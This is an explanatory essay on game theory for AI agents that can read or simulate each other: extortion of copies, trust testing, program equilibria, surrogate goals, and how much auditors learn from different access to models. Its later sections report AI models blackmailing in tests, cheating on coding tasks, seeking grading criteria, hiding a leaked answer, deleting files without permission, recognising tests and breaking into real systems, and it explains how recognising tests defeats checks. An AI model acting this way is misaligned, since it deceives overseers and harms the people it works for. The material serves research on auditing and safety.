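An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6, so she accepts it with a probability just under 5/6. He then gets slightly less on average than the $5 he would get from an even split, so he gains nothing by offering less. She gets about $3.33 on average, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused. She accepts even an offer of $1 about 56% of the time. The rule also gives a proposer no reason to commit to keeping $9 whatever happens, because he would do no better than if he offered an even split.

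The rule has worse results when applied to extortion. In the earlier illustration, the victim would have to concede just under 25% of the time to make blind threats unprofitable. If someone threatened it anyway, it would refuse about 75% of the time, and he would then carry out the threat. With a harm of 100, the victim would lose about 90 on average, compared with 100 if it always refused and 60 if it always conceded.

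If the extortionist can copy the victim's random number generator along with the rest of the program, he can see in advance whether the victim will concede this time. He would then threaten it only when it was going to concede, and would earn 0.25 × 60 − 2 = 13 on average. So the rule works only if the victim draws its random numbers from a source the extortionist can't read.

Commenters on the post raise other problems. Someone who can make a second offer might start with $1 and, if she rejects it, offer $5, which she accepts. He then gets about $7.20 on average. She could apply the rule only when she was sure an offer was his last and reject all earlier ones, but a better second offer may have an honest explanation, such as new information about what the goods are worth. She also has to know what the other side stands to gain. If she doesn't, the post advises her to refuse threats altogether.

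Another commenter asks what the agent should do about a boulder rolling towards its car. It should swerve, since the boulder won't respond to its policy. That gives an extortionist a reason to make himself look like a boulder, as companies do when they send out staff who have no authority to negotiate. The reply is that the agent should swerve for natural boulders and refuse to swerve for any that someone created to influence it. To follow this advice, the agent has to know where the boulder came from. There is also no agreed formal theory that produces these results, and one commenter recalls Yudkowsky describing that as an open problem.

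### Threats against copies

An extortionist who has a copy of an agent could also threaten to run many copies of it and make them suffer unless the agent does what he wants. This is ordinary extortion with the copies as hostages, and it works only if the agent cares what happens to them. An agent whose only goal is to sell cars, for example, would have no reason to care about them.

In a stranger version, the extortionist tries to make the agent doubt that it is the original. He says he has already started 999 copies of the agent, each in exactly its present situation, and will harm every copy that refuses. The agent can't tell which of the 1,000 it is. If it considers each equally likely, it concludes that it has a 99.9% chance of being harmed if it refuses. Only the original can give the extortionist what he wants, and he hopes it will concede out of fear that it is a copy.

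The threat works only if the extorter has a complete copy of the agent, including its instructions and memories as well as its weights, and enough computing power to run it many times. The copies must be capable of suffering, or the agent must at least care what happens to them. The copies must also be unable to tell the simulation from reality, which Kovařík and colleagues warn may be difficult to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

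Many people who have considered such threats think that an agent should ignore them. The copies run the same program as the original and receive the same inputs, so they will make the same choice, apart from any randomness. If the program refuses, all 1,000 copies refuse, and the extortionist has wasted his computing power. A single test run could have shown him that the program would refuse. Carrying out the threat after a refusal would use more computing power and gain him nothing. The agent also can't check whether the copies exist, so if it gave in, anyone could extort it by making the same claim.

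These are the same arguments as for visible refusal, with the same weaknesses. Refusal wouldn't deter an extortionist who had committed to running the copies whatever happened. Schwarz's objection would also apply to an agent with good evidence that it was one of the copies, because by refusing it would bring the harm on itself. But an agent is unlikely to have such evidence, since the extortionist can make up the copies much more easily than he can run them.

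There is some evidence that AI systems behave differently when they think a situation isn't real. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail, and did so significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. This is only a correlation, and the model was the blackmailer, not the victim. But it gives some support to the worry that a copy that suspects it is being simulated would be a poor guide to how the real system would respond to a threat.

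### What experiments have found

Most work on extorting simulated agents is theoretical. Kovařík and colleagues present proofs and worked examples, and commitment races and threats against copies are so far only thought experiments. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* noted that researchers had yet to study agents simulating one another in real strategic settings.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. The researchers wanted to test surrogate goals, which draw threats away from what an agent's principal cares about, so they first observed how language models without surrogate goals responded to ordinary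 threats.

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in as readily to pointless threats as to real ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless a rival suspends its campaign. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that models have seen few pointless threats in their training data, so they may assume that anyone who makes one has a reason to think it will work. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour before running their main experiments. They used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so current models may respond differently. But an agent with this weakness would be easy to extort without any simulation, because the extortionist wouldn't need to threaten anything the victim cared about.

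In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a meeting time and told one agent in each pair to use coercion. That agent got its preferred time in 53.5% of negotiations, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly, but 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting. The coercive agents couldn't test their threats on a copy of the other agent, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those failures they could have avoided by simulating it.

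## When does being readable help an agent?

Many worthwhile deals require one side to hand over money, data or control first, and a cautious person won't do that for an agent she can't check. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI does its job, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Each cell lists Alice's payoff, then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars.

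| | AI cooperates | AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once Alice hands over the money, Bobble earns more by cheating. She expects this and walks away, so neither of them earns anything.

### Testing before trusting

Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the AI's source code for Alice to run it in a sandbox. For $7,000, a programmer can tell her whether the AI will cooperate or cheat. If she always paid for the test, Bobble would always cooperate. But then the test would be a waste of money, so she would be tempted to skip it, and Bobble would be tempted to cheat. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides vary what they do.

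Let p be the probability that Bobble cheats. In thousands of dollars, Alice earns an average of 25(1 − p) − 100p if she trusts the AI without a test, and 25(1 − p) − 7 if she tests it first. She is willing to do either only if these are equal, so p is 7%. Now let q be the probability that she trusts the AI without a test. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and an average of 150q by cheating. These are equal when q is 1/6, so Alice tests the AI five times out of six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice loses her savings only when she skips the test and Bobble cheats, which happens about once in 86 cases.

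If the test were cheaper, Bobble would cheat less often, but Alice would use the test just as often. At a cost of $1,000, she would still use it five times out of six, and Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. By the same formulas, Alice gains from the arrangement as long as the test costs less than $20,000. Bobble gets $25,000 at any price below that, so it has a reason to make its AI testable but little reason to make testing as cheap as possible.

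Even when Alice can test Bobble, she walks away as before if she expects Bobble to cheat more than 72% of the time, because the test isn't worth paying for. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. But simulation can leave the simulated player worse off in zero-sum games and games that depend on privacy.

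The calculation also assumes that the AI can't recognise a test or can't act on that knowledge. Suppose a cheating AI recognises a fraction r of tests and behaves well in those. Even if Alice tested every time, cheating would earn Bobble 150r on average, compared with 25 for cooperating. Testing can therefore deter Bobble only if it recognises fewer than one in six tests.

### Learning the odds instead of the move

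Alice's test shows what the AI will do, unless the AI decides with a random number generator that she can't read, in which case the test shows only the odds. That privacy protects the robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, but in a game about trust it can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides.

In later work, Kovařík and colleagues show why. Bob's robot asks to borrow $100,000 from Alice and will make a profit of $40,000. If it cooperates, each side gets $20,000, and if it cheats, Bob keeps her $100,000. Testing the robot costs $2,000. If the robot cooperates with probability x, lending earns Alice, in thousands,

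20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100,

which is positive when x is above 83.3%. Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates, but he would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend to it. The same reasoning takes him down to 83.3%. He doesn't have to leave her enough profit to cover the test, because by the time she decides whether to lend, she has already paid for it. Alice can see that testing would lose her $2,000, so she doesn't test. Without a test Bob would simply cheat, so she doesn't lend either.

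This can't happen when the test shows the robot's actual move, because even a robot that rarely cheats fails the test whenever it is about to cheat.

Alice can recover some of the gain if she has a way to trust the robot partially. Suppose she can secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Cooperation then earns each side only $10,000, but a cheating robot can take only $25,000. For Alice, full trust is better than partial trust when

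120x − 100 > 35x − 25,

or when x is above 88.2%. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he keeps his robot at 88.2% instead of letting it drop to 83.3%. Alice then makes about $5,900 from lending to it, which is more than the test costs. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob still submits a robot that always cheats 8% of the time, and Alice sometimes skips the test and trusts partially. She ends up with about $3,400 on average and he with about $17,200.

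The robot must not know how far Alice trusts it, because it could then choose to cheat only when she trusts it fully. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds never helps in games where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting.

When a deal depends on a secret, both sides can be better off if an agent reveals only the probabilities behind its choice and not the choice itself. For example, a woman who protects a shared business with a random password can safely let her partner learn how she chooses it, as long as he can't learn the password. Private randomness therefore protects an agent that has something to hide, but it also makes the agent harder to trust with money. A developer whose agent both keeps secrets and handles money may want it to use private randomness to choose passwords but not to decide whether to keep a promise.

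### Programs that read each other

In these games only Alice can read the other side. When both sides can read each other, they may be able to cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which self-interest leaves everyone worse off. The payoffs below are the ones used in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

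| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| You defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 2. They can punish each other for defecting only if they play more than once.

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most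 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves. But comparing text is very brittle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version of the same program, the two versions defect against each other.

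### Defecting unless there is proof

Critch and colleagues study a less brittle program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. This is because DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

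When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, each copy will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on the other proving the same about it. The two copies do cooperate, provided the limit on proof length is high enough. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

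The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if C has a proof, then C is true, because the programs cooperate when they find the proof. Let S be a sentence that means "if S has a proof, then C is true". Suppose S has a proof. The proof system can then prove that S has a proof, and combining this with S gives a proof of C, so the programs cooperate. This argument shows that if S has a proof, then C is true. That is what S states, so the argument proves S, and C follows. Critch had earlier proved a version that works for searches of limited length.

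CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the opposite default and does worse. It never exploits anyone, but by the same logic, two copies of CUPOD prove that they will defect, and so they do. CUPOD is also easy to exploit if its search is too short. With a limit of ten characters, it can't prove that even a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets exploited. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

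DUPOC gives other agents a reason to be readable, because it defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to open their workings to each other should first adopt DUPOC-like policies, because a policy of giving the benefit of the doubt could lead to mutual defection once each side learns enough to predict the other.

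### When agents know only part of the truth

Few agents can see each other's complete code. One might know only how the other behaves in tests, or that the same company made both. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. A program with a caution level of 0.8, for instance, cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. Even DUPOC can then be exploited, because the real opponent may be one it would not knowingly cooperate with.

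The researchers used eight simple programs and varied transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it is facing. They calculated the equilibria at each level and simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 at a caution level of 0.5, but programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

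The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs, and a few results also depend on the assumed answer to an unsolved problem about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. More transparency also makes it easier for agents to collude against the people overseeing them.

### From short programs to language models

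Proofs are practical for short programs, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do. One alternative is for a program to run its opponent. If two programs always ran each other, they would never stop, because each simulation would start another. A program by Oesterheld avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent and cooperates only if the opponent does. When two copies meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running its opponent, so each level above it cooperates too.

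With ε at 5%, the programs run 19 nested simulations on average, which would take a lot of computation if each one were a large language model. The method also fails with three players. Each simulation then runs two others 95% of the time, so it starts 1.9 more on average, and the total grows without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared list of random numbers that fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

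Language models can also write short programs to act for them, so nobody has to interpret their weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models made more mistakes with strategies that used randomness.

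Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all based on the open model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's last program before writing its own next one. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can gain a point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two.

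The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not do substantially better than them. Agents of every kind generally scored highest against the cooperative ones, which lost a moderate amount to the others. The researchers used the scores to work out which kind would spread if successful agents multiplied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their score always took over.

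These results show that language models can handle readable programs, but provide little evidence that readability made them cooperate. All the agents could read each other's code, and agents can cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without being able to do so. The programs themselves read the opponent's code mostly in the first round. Later programs relied more on how the opponent had played, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

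### Surrogate goals

Readability can also reduce the damage from threats. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have given the agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. If Alice can see this goal, she could threaten to burn the money instead. She still gets what she wanted if the agent gives in, but if it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

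In the earlier illustration of extortion, the extortionist demanded 60 and would spend 20 to do 100 of harm. Suppose the victim's agent gives in 40% of the time. Without a surrogate goal, the victim loses

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84

on average. With one, the second term disappears and the victim loses 24. The extortionist gets 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 20 = 12 either way, so the victim's gain costs him nothing. This is an advantage over a policy of refusing every threat, which takes away his income and so gives him a reason to commit to threatening anyway. But the victim still makes the payments.

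A surrogate goal works only if the other side believes the agent has it. Alice has to be confident that the agent will take a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat against Bob's business, and Bob has an obvious reason to pretend that it will. She can check this if she can inspect or simulate the agent. She also needs a reason to switch to threatening to burn money, since both threats now work equally well. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but that could leave him worse off if Alice ignores the surrogate goal.

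### Making a language model respond faithfully

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat ordinary threats and threats to burn money alike. They gave each of their 101 scenarios a second version, in which the threatener threatens to burn money instead. They then compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before they added the surrogate goal with how often it gave in to the money-burning threat afterwards.

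The researchers tried four methods. In the simplest, they explained surrogate goals in a prompt and told the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to give the same answers to money-burning threats as it had given to ordinary ones. The third used three separate requests. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The fourth was the same, except that they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

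Using a fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user may be less inclined to give in. An extortionist who noticed this would go back to ordinary threats.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money but nobody was making a threat, to check that the agents didn't start protecting banknotes in those cases too. The table gives the approximate changes in behaviour in these scenarios. The figure for the prompt is for models that reasoned before answering, and the two three-step methods share a row.

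| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it is nearly as faithful as fine-tuning and has fewer side effects. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model handles the request as it normally would. The simple prompt changed behaviour by more than 10% when models answered without reasoning first. It also substantially lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

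The models are old, and the results also have gaps. In the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiment also tested only the victim's side, so it doesn't show whether a real extortionist would check for a surrogate goal, believe it was real and change his threat.

### Making conflict cheaper for everyone

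A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side better off whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes another in its research agenda. Two agents could agree that if their negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose each demands 60 of a resource worth 100, so negotiations fail. If a real war would destroy half the resource and each agent is equally likely to win, each would get on average 25 by fighting and 50 by honouring the simulation.

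These agents keep their original demands and reduce only the harm from failing to agree. They don't have to agree on what is fair, unlike the agents that went to war over two definitions of a fair share.

This creates a moral hazard. If failure does less harm, an agent may demand 80 instead of 60, much as a fully insured driver may take less care. Its partner might expect this and refuse to take part. The agenda considers two conditions that could reassure the partner. Participation independence means that the agent makes the same demands as it would if the partner refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the partner would refuse. An agent that demands 60 whether or not the partner takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known the partner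 would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

Nobody can check either condition by watching what an agent does, because both concern what it would have done in a different situation. Someone who can read or run the agent might be able to check them. Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents would each choose to join a safe Pareto improvement that leaves none of them worse off than if it had given in completely. One of those assumptions is that agents can verify exactly how the others would have responded to different commitments. The agenda includes the question of whether surrogate goals could work with less verification, since a partner might only need to verify that the agent's goal has changed.

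The proof assumes that agents commit independently, and the group has not yet established exactly what happens when one commits first. Agents could also prefer different improvements and fight over which to use. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so a developer who waits could lose the option. A sensible safety rule might also accidentally prevent an agent from adopting them. For example, an AI system that may never change its values without human approval can't adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available.

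The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

### Proving one fact about the right program

An agent that reveals everything to win one partner's trust also reveals its weaknesses to anyone who wants to attack it. But a partner rarely needs to know everything. Alice needs to know whether Bobble's AI will return her money, but not its investment strategy or its weights. DUPOC likewise searches for a proof of a single statement. Cryptographers can use zero-knowledge proofs to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

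An agent could also commit to revealing private information only under certain conditions, as DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have modelled. A seller's agent, for example, might reveal the lowest price it would accept only to a buyer's agent that had provably committed to splitting the gains equally. Without that commitment, the buyer could offer only the lowest price and keep all the gains. If neither side reveals anything, they may miss a deal that would have suited both.

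Even a valid proof is useless if it concerns the wrong program. If Bobble could show Alice one AI and run another, she would learn nothing from her $7,000 test about what would happen to her savings. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants, the programs can sustain only the outcomes that were already stable when players couldn't read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both sides defect.

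A customer who uses an AI system through a chat window is in a similar position. She sees how it responds to the requests she tries, but the company can change the model or its instructions afterwards, and even an unchanged model may behave differently on other requests. Her tests can deter cheating only if the system can't tell them apart from the real transaction.

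## What do overseers learn from the same access?

An auditor who has only a chat window is in much the same position as that customer. If she finds a request that makes the model misbehave, she has proved that the fault exists, but finding none doesn't prove the fault is absent, because she may have asked the wrong questions. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

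### What each kind of access adds

The results of black-box tests depend on the auditor's choice of questions, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped the request, which matters if somebody later runs the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

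An auditor can use gradients to search for attacks that nobody would think to try, such as the unreadable suffixes that GCG produces. Casper and colleagues present white-box attacks as more effective and efficient than black-box ones. That was well established for image classifiers but has held up less well for language models, as Ehghaghi and colleagues showed when they compared GCG with templates. Even so, gradients are more useful to an auditor than to an attacker, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while an auditor wants to find as many different failures as possible.

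An overseer with access to a model's activations can disturb them directly instead of looking for text that has the same effect. If the model stays safe under such disturbances, she has more assurance than if it had only resisted prompts. She can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. Queries can turn up examples of pandering but can't rule it out. If a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, though, the model would have little basis for treating the two differently. A classifier that could tell wouldn't show that the model panders, because a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" probably represents that fact whether or not it affects the answers.

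Fine-tuning lets the auditor look for abilities the model doesn't show in normal use. If a few harmful examples are enough to undo the model's refusals, she learns that outsiders could do the same if the weights leaked or the developer sold fine-tuning as a service.

Outside-the-box access can reveal problems that predate the model. Casper and colleagues cite work by Birhane and by Thiel, who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Internal test results also show an auditor what the developer has already checked, so she can spend her time on something else.

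*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide evidence about the actual system, whatever its internal design, and carry less risk than deeper access. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee doesn't hold for a model that can recognise a test, because it may behave differently during one. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since one argues that black-box access is necessary for an audit and the other that it isn't sufficient.

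### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting errors in the grading. Some of the training text was made-up documents describing those errors. They then trained the model to conceal this objective.

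Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in ways designed to reveal the objective, and examining its activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into "features", which people can often label with a concept such as deception.

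The experiment is good evidence that deeper access helps, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The made-up documents were in that data, so a team that had it could have learned a great deal from a text search. Also, only one team lacked the extra access, and a different team might have done better with the same queries.

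### Repeating the experiment with AI auditors

An AI agent can repeat such an experiment by starting afresh, which people can't do once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with example conversations in some copies and with made-up documents about the model in others. At first, the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

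The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
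|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote varied prompts for the tool, ran them all and returned the results. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. On models planted with documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points.

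This result is weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than it appears, because the best-performing tools need more than a chat window. To have the model continue raw text or write the user's next message, an auditor has to control the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the speakers. Anyone running an open model has that control, but an auditor of a closed model would have to ask the developer for it.

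The white-box tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Altering activations to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

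Deeper access did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in one of 16 investigations with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. But with two of the tools that used a helper model, it succeeded in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, none of the white-box tools helped. The agent got its clue by making that model write users' messages, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

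Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that their models closely resemble ones whose faults arose naturally. They planted each behaviour with a short burst of training on one subject, which other researchers have found changes a small and easily read part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually over the whole of training may be more diffuse and harder to find. The average success rate across all the tools already varied widely with the training method. It was 51% when the behaviour was planted with documents and the model had the weaker training against confessing, but 22% when the behaviour was planted with conversations and the model had the stronger training. In that hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a future model with a fault of its own.

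Queries may also be less effective at finding other kinds of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

### What outsiders have found in open models

Sheshadri and colleagues could build their 56 models only because Meta had published Llama's weights. Minder and colleagues (2025) studied open models by comparing their activations before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent given this comparison inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. The method requires both versions of the model, which few people outside the developer have for a closed model.

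Some findings that help attackers are also findings about safety. Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction, for example, showed everyone else how easily open models' safety training could be removed. The privacy tests in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* also relied on open models, because the tests required access to the models' full reasoning.

### Looking inside before release

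Developers have the deepest access, and some now report what they find with it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using a sparse autoencoder to monitor the model's training. The company regularly sampled records of training tasks and flagged those in which a worrying feature, such as one for deception, was stronger than in about 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged records into groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

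In one flagged record, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to delete them, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered doing this. The solution was valid, so a check of the outcome would have found nothing wrong, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general. In another record, the model searched the computer for the criteria that graders would use to score its work, and found them. Anyone reading that record could have seen the search, so in that case the feature mainly helped Anthropic find the record among a very large number of others.

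Features can also help overseers distinguish accidents from deception. Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model's search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that this was a mistake. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted that answer with a deliberately widened margin of error, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. Anthropic found such cover-ups only rarely, and has not seen them in the final version.

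Some of the findings are about what causes a model's behavior, which is hard to learn by querying it. When researchers added activations associated with calm to an early version of the model, it deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding activations associated with caution or frustration had the opposite effect.

The findings on test awareness may be the most important for anyone who relies on tests. Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, then searched the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behaviour tests, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary work inside the company, it found signs in seven, or 0.3%. In one test with a user who seemed suicidal,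 the model wrote only about a person in distress, while the descriptions referred to the exchange as an AI safety test. In a check that a black-box auditor can't run, the researchers suppressed the activations linked to test awareness in an earlier version of the model. That version became modestly more willing to assist misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

These tools are far from precise. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details, and a second method of measuring test awareness agreed with them only weakly. A feature's label can also be misleading. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model refuse to look for passwords rather than look harder, apparently because the feature also represented such code as bad. The researchers had trouble tracing changes in behaviour during training to particular features. In some cases they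 found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases, which requires outside-the-box access but not interpretability.

The system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. This finding helps explain the behaviour, but Anthropic released the model with it still present.

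### What inspection missed

Anthropic had examined its models with every kind of access, but its inspections did not prepare it for what happened in some cybersecurity tests built by a partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and in four cases it broke into real systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by the disclosure of these incidents.

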